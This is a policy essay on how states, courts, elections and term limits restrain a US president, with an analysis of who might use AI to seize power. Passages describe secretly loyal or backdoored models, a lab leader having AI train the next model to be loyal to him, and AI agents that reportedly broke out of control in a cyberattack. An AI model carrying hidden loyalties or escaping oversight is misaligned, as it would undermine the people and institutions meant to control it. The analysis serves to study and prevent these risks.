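State governments can refuse to help a president without winning a vote in Congress. State and local agencies employ roughly 800,000 police officers, while the federal government had about 137,000 in 2020, before its recent hiring for immigration enforcement. State prosecutors bring most criminal cases, and can sometimes charge federal officials whom a president has pardoned. States also run elections, charter companies and write much of consumer law. Companies usually need local land-use approval to build data centres, and state regulators oversee many of the utilities that would supply the power.

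States have already used some of these powers on the labs. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

### The right to refuse

Under the anti-commandeering rule, the federal government can't order states to carry out its programmes. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't make local sheriffs run background checks on people buying handguns. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because Congress can't tell a state legislature which laws to pass or keep.

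Suppose the AI system in the visa example has found the address of everyone who has overstayed. ICE could ask Illinois police to make the arrests, and Illinois could refuse. ICE would then have to use its own officers, which would slow it down considerably. But a state's refusal matters much less when software can do the whole job, as when an agency stops benefit payments.

States can also withhold data from the federal government, though they have to check that their suppliers do the same. In 2025, Illinois's secretary of state said an audit had found that a company running license-plate cameras had given federal border agents access to Illinois data, in violation of state law.

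A state can't stop federal officers from enforcing valid federal law, and it generally can't regulate how federal agencies operate. California couldn't forbid the Pentagon to use AI for surveillance, for example. Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws that regulate private companies. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of Congress barring states from regulating airline prices and routes. Preemption normally requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises, so an executive order isn't enough.

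The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 it ruled that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercion. A president needs Congress's authority to add conditions of his own.

### What state AI laws require

At least 38 states had laws on some aspect of AI by January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Most state AI laws don't concern frontier models. For instance, Minnesota's 2026 act bans "nudification" tools, which make realistic intimate images of people from ordinary photographs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target frontier labs.

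| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main targets | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plans | Publish and follow them | Publish and follow them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
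| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Illinois lawmakers took up the regulation of frontier developers in SB 315.

These laws would probably reveal little about misuse by the federal government. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Using a model to profile voters wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If officials took a lab's weights without permission, the lab would have to report it as a serious incident only if it caused death or injury.

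An engineer who discovered that her employer was building a secret loyalty into a military model would have a better case for protection, since such a model could contribute to mass violence. She would still risk prosecution if she revealed classified details. Some lawmakers want outside audits, which might also uncover a secret loyalty, but the federal government could refuse the auditors clearance to examine a classified model.

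General consumer law may be more useful because it gives state attorneys general the power to investigate. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and that every major lab faces the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing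 OpenAI over harm from its chatbots.

An attorney general could use the same powers to ask a lab what the White House had demanded. The lab might welcome the question, but federal officials could claim that the answer was classified. A state may also hesitate to antagonise its richest industry. California did sue OpenAI, even though AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped move the state's budget from deficit to surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

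### The case for one national rule

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order argues that 50 sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and could cause the United States to lose its lead over its rivals. It also objects that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders, and that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. When he signed it, Trump said that if a project needed every state's approval, one hostile state could block it.

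This is a reasonable argument for a national standard. A lab can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state, so a rule that California's voters choose can affect everyone. The argument about start-ups is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. The order also sought to restrain state laws before any national standard existed. Until Congress passed one, removing state rules would leave the executive as the main regulator of companies it already buys from and can punish.

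The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and she did so on 9 January 2026. The order also told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. It told other agencies to consider whether they could make grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that politicians from both parties had objected to the order.

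### Pressure without a court ruling

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act before it took effect in June. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI argued that the act would force it to retrain its model to express the state's views, while the department argued that the act itself authorised discrimination, because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

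No judge ruled on the merits of the lawsuits. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a weaker act that replaced the original and relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado had already delayed the original act, and the governor had doubted it for a long time.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it asked a federal judge to block the nudification ban three days before it took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited so long to sue. He didn't rule on its free speech claim, and xAI has appealed.

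The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July, proposing a policy statement under which federal consumer law could override parts of an act like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), neither the commission's theory nor the Justice Department's task force had produced a ruling that displaced a state AI law by the end of November.

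Congress could decide whether states may regulate AI, but it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. Under *Murphy*, Congress can't simply order state legislatures not to pass laws, which complicates such a ban. A court might still uphold the ban by reading it as giving AI companies a right to be free of state rules, which is how the Supreme Court interprets the Airline Deregulation Act.

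The current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. This would preserve more of the states' role, although courts would have to decide which laws count as stricter. Because Democrats are about to take over the House, Trahan's approach probably has a better chance there than a simple ban on state laws.

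### Who commands the National Guard

Each state has a National Guard of mostly part-time soldiers who normally answer to the governor. The law Trump used to take command of them, section 12406 of Title 10, allows a president to do so if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 prohibits using the federal military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

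In June 2025, President Trump took control of 4,000 California National Guard members over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. Newsom sued. A district judge ruled against the deployment, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court let it continue because it thought judges should defer heavily to the president. Trump then ordered Guard troops to Portland and Chicago, also over the governors' objections. For Chicago, he called up 300 Illinois Guard members on 4 October and sent in troops from Texas the next day. A judge blocked their deployment within a week.

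On 23 December the Supreme Court refused, by 6–3, to lift that block. The reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depends on the meaning of "regular forces". Both sides had assumed the phrase meant civilian officers, such as ICE agents, until the justices asked about it. The Court held that it probably means the full-time military. On that reading, a president must have legal authority to enforce the law with the military, and find the military insufficient, before he can call up the Guard under this provision.

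The government claimed that presidents have an inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and property. It also argued that the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't bar such protection, because protection doesn't count as executing the laws. The majority answered that, if so, the Guard provision wouldn't cover the mission either, because it applies only to executing the laws.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried that in an emergency, such as a mob about to storm a federal courthouse before the army could arrive, the president might be unable to use the nearest Guard unit. He also warned that presidents might now send the regular military instead. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented.

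The ruling is preliminary and doesn't decide how far judges can question a president's account of the facts. It also protects only states whose governors object. Roll Call (2025) notes that Louisiana's Republican governor wanted Guard troops in his state. Washington, D.C., has no governor to object. The Associated Press' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reports that an appeals court was still considering the deployment there more than a year after it began.

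Trump withdrew the troops from all three cities but said he might return with a stronger force. On 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1, with one of Trump's appointees in the majority, that the Los Angeles deployment had been illegal (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, 2026). The judges found that his claim of a rebellion fell outside any "range of honest judgment" (Fox LA, *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*). The ruling gave California a useful precedent, but it came ten months after the troops had left, too late to prevent a deployment that lasted about half a year.

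### The Insurrection Act

A president has a stronger option in the Insurrection Act, a set of laws that lets him use the army or the Guard inside the country. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* describes its three main provisions. A president can send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. He can also send them without the state's consent if obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or conspiracy deprives people of their rights or obstructs federal law.

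There are good reasons for the president's power to take command of a state's National Guard. In 1957 Arkansas's governor used the Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard, sent in the army and had soldiers escort the students inside. A rule that always let governors refuse to give up command would have protected segregation.

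But the Insurrection Act's wording is broad enough for a president to misuse. In an 1827 case the Supreme Court treated the president as the sole judge of whether an emergency justified calling up the militia, and the administration argues that courts can't review his decision. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (Braver 2026) argues that judges must examine the act's history before they defer. *Trump v. Illinois* suggests that the justices would at least interpret the act's terms. The government would also have to explain why it told the justices that regular soldiers, whose main job is to defeat foreign enemies, were poorly suited to protecting federal officers in Chicago.

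### Drones instead of soldiers from the state

In the same brief, the administration praised Guard members for their local knowledge and ties to the community. Those ties also make them harder to misuse. A Guard member from Chicago might refuse to fire on a crowd that could include her neighbours, and she returns to her civilian job when her deployment ends.

If the president could send federally owned armed drones and AI systems, he wouldn't need to call up the National Guard. *Trump v. Illinois* would then offer little protection, because section 12406 concerns members and units of the Guard. The state would also lose its simplest ground for suing, that the president has taken troops from the governor's command. It would have to show some other injury, such as interference with its own police.

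The Posse Comitatus Act should still apply to the army's drones, since it covers the use of "any part" of the army. It doesn't cover civilian agencies such as Customs and Border Protection, which flew a large surveillance drone over the Los Angeles protests in June 2025. A president could therefore avoid the act by giving the drones to the Department of Homeland Security, although the Fourth Amendment would still limit searches and the use of force.

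No federal agency has a robot force that could occupy an American city, so a president still needs people to do it. The administration has looked for more people, and in a Homeland Security memo it considered using National Guard troops as immigration officers, according to *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement* (Tubman, 2026). No court has tested the legal theory behind that idea. Congress could extend the Posse Comitatus Act to armed autonomous systems, whichever department owns them, before the technology arrives.

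### Delay without equal access

States are most useful against a president who needs years to dismantle checks on his power. They can make him hire his own officers, defend each policy in court and answer questions from attorneys general he can't fire. Because the states act separately, he would also have to overcome many of them. Governors may cooperate with a president of their own party, but a president rarely has allies in charge of every large state.

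State governments have no way to match the president's access to AI. Trump's June 2026 order lets participating labs give federal agencies early access to new models, but it has no similar provision for the states. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but states have far less money for compute than the federal government. The administration requested $46 billion for government AI infrastructure, which is more than many states spend in a year.

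States can run open-weight models, which trail the best public ones by some months. These are good enough to search court records or check an agency's statistics, but they may not find the same security flaws as a new model that only federal officials can use. If those officials used such a model to break into a state's police network, the state could sue once it found out, but its engineers would have had no equivalent model to find and fix the flaw first. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by giving state cybersecurity teams early access to new models on the same terms as federal teams.

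## Elections, term limits and the transfer of power

State officials can slow a president down, and they run the elections that can remove him. Under the Twentieth Amendment, a president's four-year term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not he has conceded defeat. Voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, so a national election falls halfway through each presidential term.

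The president has little formal control over these elections. The Constitution's Elections Clause lets states set the rules for congressional elections and lets Congress change them. John Jones, a former federal judge, points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Justice Department's Interference Before Midterms Was Unsuccessful, Unprofessional and Unprecedented* (2026) that the clause gives the executive branch no role. Thousands of county and city offices print the ballots and count the votes. A president would have to corrupt many of these offices to fake a national result, including some that his opponents run, though a few counties might be enough in a very close election.

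A president couldn't stay in office by cancelling the election either. His term would still end on 20 January, and the Speaker of the House would become acting president. If House elections had been cancelled too, the president pro tempore of the Senate would take over instead, because two-thirds of senators would still be in office.

### Could a president serve a third term?

Franklin Roosevelt won four presidential elections. In response, the Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, provided that nobody "shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Trump won in 2016 and 2024. In March 2025 he said he was "not joking" about a third term, but that October he said it was "pretty clear" he wasn't allowed to run.

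The main legal argument for a third term relies on the word "elected" in the Twenty-second Amendment. Supporters say the amendment only stops people from electing a president a third time, and doesn't make him ineligible to hold the office. On this reading, the Twelfth Amendment, which bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from becoming vice president, would let a twice-elected president run for vice president. He could then become president again if his running mate won and resigned. A former president might also become Speaker, who doesn't have to be a member of the House, and succeed to the presidency if the president and vice president both resigned.

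Most constitutional scholars reject this reading because it would defeat the amendment's purpose. They also think that "ineligible" naturally covers someone the Constitution bars from being elected. The argument has some basis, since Congress considered wording that would have barred a two-term president from holding the office at all, and chose narrower language. No court has ruled on the question. The plan would also need voters to support a candidate who intended to resign, and the candidate to actually resign after taking office.

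A president's supporters could try to change the Constitution instead, as a Republican congressman proposed in January 2025. An amendment needs two-thirds votes in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 states, so either party can easily block it. Repealing term limits would let voters keep a president they like, but this democratic argument is weaker if a president can spend eight years building an automated bureaucracy that helps him win again.

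A compliant court would be a greater danger. El Salvador's constitution had long been understood to forbid consecutive presidential terms. In 2021 legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges on its highest constitutional court. The new judges allowed him to run again, and he won in 2024. An American president would need the Senate's help to replace judges, and AI would make little difference to that.

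### Who refused in 2020

After losing the November 2020 election to Joe Biden, Trump spent two months trying to overturn the result. He and his allies filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. He also asked Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin there.

Several of Trump's appointees refused to help. ProPublica reports that in December the attorney general, William Barr, asked government cybersecurity experts about claims that machines in Antrim County, Michigan, had switched votes. They explained that a clerk had made a mistake, and a hand count later confirmed that there had been no fraud. Barr told Trump this and offered his resignation. Days later, White House lawyers helped stop a plan to seize voting machines. When Trump considered putting a supporter, Jeffrey Clark, in charge of the Justice Department,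 many of its leaders threatened to resign.

| Who refused | What Trump wanted | Could AI have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raffensperger | A different result in Georgia | No, because state law gave him the authority |
| Republican legislative leaders in Michigan and Arizona | Help in replacing Biden's electors | No, because legislators would have had to act |
| Cybersecurity experts and Barr | Support for claims of fraud | Partly, since a model could write a convincing false report |
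| Justice Department leaders | A department that backed those claims | Partly, since a model could do much of the work of people who resigned |
| Judges | Rulings in his favour | No |
| Vice President Mike Pence | Rejection of Biden's electoral votes | No, because the Constitution gave Pence the role of presiding |

AI could therefore have replaced some people inside the executive branch, but not the officials whose legal powers came from outside it. Congress has since strengthened those officials' position. A 2022 law confirms that the vice president's role in counting electoral votes is ceremonial, and raises the number of members needed to object to a state's votes from one in each chamber to a fifth of each chamber.

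A president can replace his own officials without AI. Before the midterms, ProPublica identified at least 75 federal employees who had helped protect the 2020 result and found that nearly all had left their posts. Trump had put about two dozen people in positions that could affect elections, including ten who had worked to overturn his defeat. The administration says it wants to make elections safer and stop noncitizens from voting. Loyal appointees can already replace the most senior officials who refused to help overturn the 2020 result. AI would let those appointees do more without the career staff who used to advise them.

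### The 2026 midterms

The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House, according to The Korea Times, and nine in the Senate. Three House races were still undecided in early December. Skinner reported that the Democrat in the Minnesota race led by 324 votes and that officials expected to certify the recount on 8 December. Louisiana's runoffs were due on 12 December.

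According to IBTimes UK's *'Absolutely Willing'* (2026), Trump said in January that "we shouldn't even have an election", and about a month before the midterms he wouldn't rule out sending immigration officers to polling places. On election night he said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (Green and Pager, *Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections*).

Trump's administration had tried to change how the elections worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *Democratic state officials, USPS battle over Trump mail ballot rule* describes an order on mail voting that he signed in March. The order directed the Postal Service to require states to submit lists of mail voters at least 60 days before an election, and the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens in each state.

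The Supreme Court initially sided with the administration in August, according to Whitehurst and Riccardi (2026) in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on mail voting restrictions*. Judges then blocked the Postal Service's mail voting rule, and in September the Supreme Court refused to revive it for the midterms, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting. A separate ruling by Carl Nichols, a judge appointed by Trump, also blocks the rule for later federal elections. The administration didn't appeal that ruling, but twelve Republican state attorneys general did, according to Wang (2026) in *GOP state officials push to revive Trump's mail voting restrictions*.

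In October the Justice Department sued California and asked a judge to order officials to set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people it called likely noncitizens. It argued that officials couldn't retrieve an ineligible ballot once they had separated it from its envelope. Judge David Carter refused, writing that "once a vote is segregated, lasting harm has occurred", according to KJZZ's *Judge denies the Justice Department's bid to stop processing California ballots* (2026). An appeals court and the Supreme Court also declined to intervene. The department moved to drop the case within days of the election.

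The department's other lawsuit concerned Alaska, where two candidates for the Senate were called Dan Sullivan. Trump had ordered the case, according to Hanson (2026), in *DOJ Drops 'Decoy Dan' Lawsuit Over Peltola's Alaska Senate Win*. The department wanted to stop Alaska from certifying the result if the Republican senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. There was some reason to investigate, because documents appeared to show that the campaign of the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit the second Sullivan, which she denies. But the judge found that the law the department cited gave it no right to sue, and that the department couldn't explain how to discover what voters had meant without violating the secret ballot, according to Mollman (2026), in *Obama-appointed judge rejects Trump bid to block Alaska Senate results*. Lawyers for Alaska's Republican-controlled government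 also called the case "meritless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration moves to drop challenge to Alaska's U.S. Senate race* (2026). Peltola won an outright majority, and the department moved to end the case.

The midterms are strong evidence that a president who controls the federal agencies can still lose badly and accept the result. Judges also ruled much faster than they had on tariffs. Jones attributes the late rulings partly to courts' reluctance to disrupt an election after voting has begun. That reluctance protects voters from a president's last-minute changes, but it could also leave in place changes he made months earlier.

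A close result would have been a harder test. If control of the Senate had depended on a few hundred votes in Alaska, the president would have had much more reason to keep contesting the result. His own office wasn't at stake either, and he keeps its powers until January 2029.

### What experiments on AI persuasion measured

AI could help a president avoid such a defeat by changing voters' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

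| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

AI did better mainly because it could make more claims. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which would help a dishonest campaign.

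The remaining experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on real petition-signing.

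When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Nobody in these experiments cast a vote, so the results can't show whether AI changed the outcome of any race in 2026. A campaign would also struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length of the policy conversations. If 5 per cent of a state's voters did so, and each point of changed opinion produced a point of vote share, which is very generous, the conversations would change the margin by about 1.3 points if they took place just before the election and about 0.2 points if they took place months earlier. Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points in 2020, so either change could matter in a race that close, but neither would have prevented a defeat as large as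 the one in 2026. The other party could also use persuasive AI, unless the president had access to a much better model.

### Better lists, forged evidence and lawsuits

Keeping opponents from voting may be easier than persuading them. Federal officials made a list of alleged noncitizen voters in California by matching voter files with government and commercial databases, according to CalMatters' *Judge rejects Trump administration bid to set aside 20,000 California ballots*. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, couldn't find 8,880 of the list's 20,930 names in the state's current voter file, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). They also found at least 22 people on the list who appeared to be citizens.

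A better AI system would make fewer mistakes, but even a small error rate matters when it checks millions of people. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of California's roughly 23 million registered voters, it would name about 23,000 eligible people, more than the department's entire list. AI could also write a different, plausible justification for each challenge, and local officials would have to check every one.

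Judge James Boasberg ruled that the administration had probably violated the Elections Clause, according to The Blaze's *Judge Boasberg sides against Trump administration over 20,000 'likely noncitizen' voters* (2026). That objection, unlike the one about accuracy, would apply even to a perfect list. The risk is therefore greater in states whose officials want to use a federal list. Federal law generally stops states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but a list sent earlier could do more damage.

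Forged evidence would be most useful after the vote. For example, a president's allies could release a fake video of an election worker destroying ballots. Most American votes leave a paper record, so officials could recount the ballots, as they did in Antrim County. But the forgery might help federal agents seize the ballots first. Just Security points out that agents need a judge's warrant to seize a state's ballots. The judge normally hears only from the government at that stage, and might have no way to tell that the video was fake. The administration has also removed the federal cybersecurity staff who specialised in elections and used to help disprove such claims.

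AI could also plan the legal campaign. A model could compare every state's election code, find the officials with the most discretion and the shortest deadlines, and draft hundreds of lawsuits before polling day. It couldn't create legal authority, which the administration lacked in several of the 2026 cases. But a president might learn from it to start earlier. Justice Kavanaugh voted to keep the mail-ballot rule blocked because officials had too little time to prepare for it, though he noted a "fair prospect" that the Postal Service had the power to issue it. The opposition could use similar models to find the same weak points, then ask courts or legislatures to fix them.

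### Could AI change faster than elections can respond?

One objection to relying on elections is that they may be too infrequent. Voters choose a president on the basis of the AI he could use that year, but he might have much more capable systems before they can vote again. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double six times in two years and twelve times in four:

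2⁶ = 64 and 2¹² = 4,096

A system that could do a day's work at the start of a term could then do about three months' work by the midterms, and about sixteen years' work by the end.

Recent measurements can't confirm that such a trend will continue, or even that it still holds, because the newest models are at the limit of what existing tests can reliably measure. A model that can complete a sixteen-year project would also need access to government data, officials willing to use it, and some way to make people obey before it gave anyone political power. Still, the illustration shows why a midterm result is weak evidence about the end of the same term. Voters in 2026 restrained a president whose agencies still depended on people, and they couldn't test what he would do with much stronger AI in 2028.

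A president in his last term can't lose another election, so unpopularity threatens him less. But his party's candidates still have to face the voters. Outlook India (2026) reports that around seven in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said Congress was doing too little to check presidential power, so Republicans who want to win in 2028 have a reason to distance themselves from the president.

Term limits also make it harder to disguise an attempt to stay in office. A first-term president can claim that he won a disputed election, as Trump did in 2020. A president who has already won twice would have to defy the Twenty-second Amendment or find a way around it, although he could still try to rig the election for a chosen successor. His strongest motive might be fear of prosecution. The day before the midterms, Trump said he would issue pre-emptive pardons to staff and allies if he needed to.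 These pardons would at least give them less reason to help him stay.

Every transfer of power depends on the government obeying a different person from noon on 20 January. Soldiers and civil servants did this in 2021, but an AI system trained to obey a particular president might not. Government AI systems should take orders from whoever lawfully holds the office, and the outgoing president shouldn't be able to change whom they obey. Their designers would also have to decide which source the systems should rely on if two people claim to have won. Congress's count of the electoral votes would be a much safer choice than a statement from the White House.

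## Whether the executive is a greater risk than the other candidates

The midterms showed that American voters can restrain a president, but they can't vote out the head of a frontier lab or the leaders of China. A president could therefore be dangerous without being the greatest danger. Any ranking has to combine judgements about who is most likely to try to seize power, whose attempt is most likely to succeed, and whose success would do the most harm.

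### How the reach of the harm changes the ranking

The figures in this table are invented. Ending democracy in the United States counts as 100 points of harm. Making China's autocracy permanent counts as 20, because its citizens already have little say in who governs them. An American who went on to control most of the world counts as 1,000. Expected harm is the chance of a successful seizure multiplied by its points.

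| | Chance of an attempt | Chance an attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful seizure | Expected harm if confined to one country | Expected harm if a US seizure reaches the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 20% | 20% | 4% | 4 | 40 |
| Lab leader | 5% | 40% | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| US military or security official | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| China's leadership | 60% | 50% | 30% | 6 | 6 |

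China's leadership ranks highest for expected harm if the harm stays in one country, but the president ranks first and China's leadership third if an American seizure of power affects the rest of the world. Other changes would also alter the ranking. If the lab leader's chance of attempting a seizure rose from 5 per cent to more than 10, the lab leader would overtake the president. If China led in AI and its rulers could extend their control abroad, the expected harm from them would be 300.

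Davidson gave Filan a reason to think that a coup in the United States would extend the dictator's power to other countries. Many groups share power there now, some are committed to trade and to allies such as Britain, and American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. He therefore doubts that a democratic United States would dominate the world even if it led in AI. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners as much as possible, and could otherwise ignore their interests. But this would work only if other countries could not buy comparable AI elsewhere, and Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones.

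### What forecasters have estimated

Davidson explained to Filan how he reached his rough estimate of a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Either the government would then take control of it, or power would stay with chief executives who face few effective checks. He also expected these executives to use AI to increase their influence at least a little. His example was Elon Musk, who he said was altering the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk liked.

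He was less sure that anyone would do something egregious, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Two such steps at 40 per cent each would give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly consistent with his estimate of 10 per cent. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from a lab or from the executive and the two chances might need to be added together. In another 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he applied the 10 per cent to the next 30 years and guessed that the risk without AI would be around 2 per cent.

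Davidson has given no separate figures for presidents and lab leaders. He told Filan there were considerations "on both sides of the ledger". A lab's leaders get exclusive access to its newest models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in a company to get such access. But a lab leader would have to hide what he was doing, while a president can demand obedient AI openly.

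Later estimates don't settle the question:

- **Lab leaders.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* in October 2025. Its team's guesses that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. The group gave no matching figure for a president.
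- **Power concentration in general.** Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts put power centralisation among the five most severe. On average they gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These estimates don't distinguish between the people who might hold the power.
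- **Priorities.** In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from taking over with AI. They were attending an event on existential risk, and one critic complained that its organisers had promoted essays making this case.
- **Influence.** Almost 70 per cent of the 350 experts whom the think tank CFR surveyed in 2026 expected frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75 per cent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. A company can have a great deal of leverage over a government without being able to overthrow it.

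No public survey or forecast appears to give separate odds of a president, a lab leader and a general seizing power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the chance of AI killing humanity. The same is true of coups that depend on technology nobody has built yet, so the reasons behind estimates of coup risk are more useful than the numbers.

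### Lab leaders

The best argument for ranking lab leaders above the president is that they get access first and control how the models are trained. If AI systems come to do most of a lab's research, a chief executive could have one generation secretly make the next loyal to him, and Forethought warns that this loyalty could spread to military systems. He might not need the existing military, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company at the technological frontier could quickly build its own automated force.

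He would still have to keep the secret for a long time. Davidson pointed out to Filan that someone might test a stored copy of the model years later with a better method and discover what the company had done. A real military would also use hundreds of different AI systems to control its equipment, and its staff already look for signs of foreign interference. A single model would have to compromise all of these systems without anyone noticing.

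A company's chief executive would also have to trust a model that he had trained to deceive everyone else. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving him would look the same from outside as one using him for its own ends, and hopes this might deter him. In the project's scenario, one company leads its American rivals by three to six months. In 2026 the leading labs' public models were much closer together than that, although their unreleased models may not have been.

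The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the executive branch is currently more powerful than the leaders of AI labs, since no lab leader has comparable power over a president. This could change if AI took over most of a lab's research, because the lab's CEO would then need far fewer employees who might expose an attempt to seize power.

Davidson said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that he expects a lab leader would be a more competent dictator than a head of state. That could make life under such a leader less bad, for instance in a pandemic, but would also make them harder to remove.

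### Military and security officials

Officials who buy and configure military AI are closer to the weapons than a president or a lab leader. Davidson thinks they would be better placed than commanders in the field to make the AI loyal to themselves. They might not need all of the military's AI. He told Filan that controlling a tenth could be enough if the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

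However, an official acting alone has no good reason to give for why the machines should obey him. A president can cite his authority as commander-in-chief, and he can fire the official. Davidson expects that a coup using drones like today's would probably need some source of legitimacy, such as a president who supported it and pressed the rest of the military not to intervene. Military officials are therefore more dangerous as a president's helpers than as his rivals, at least until automated forces are strong enough to defeat everyone else.

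### China's leadership

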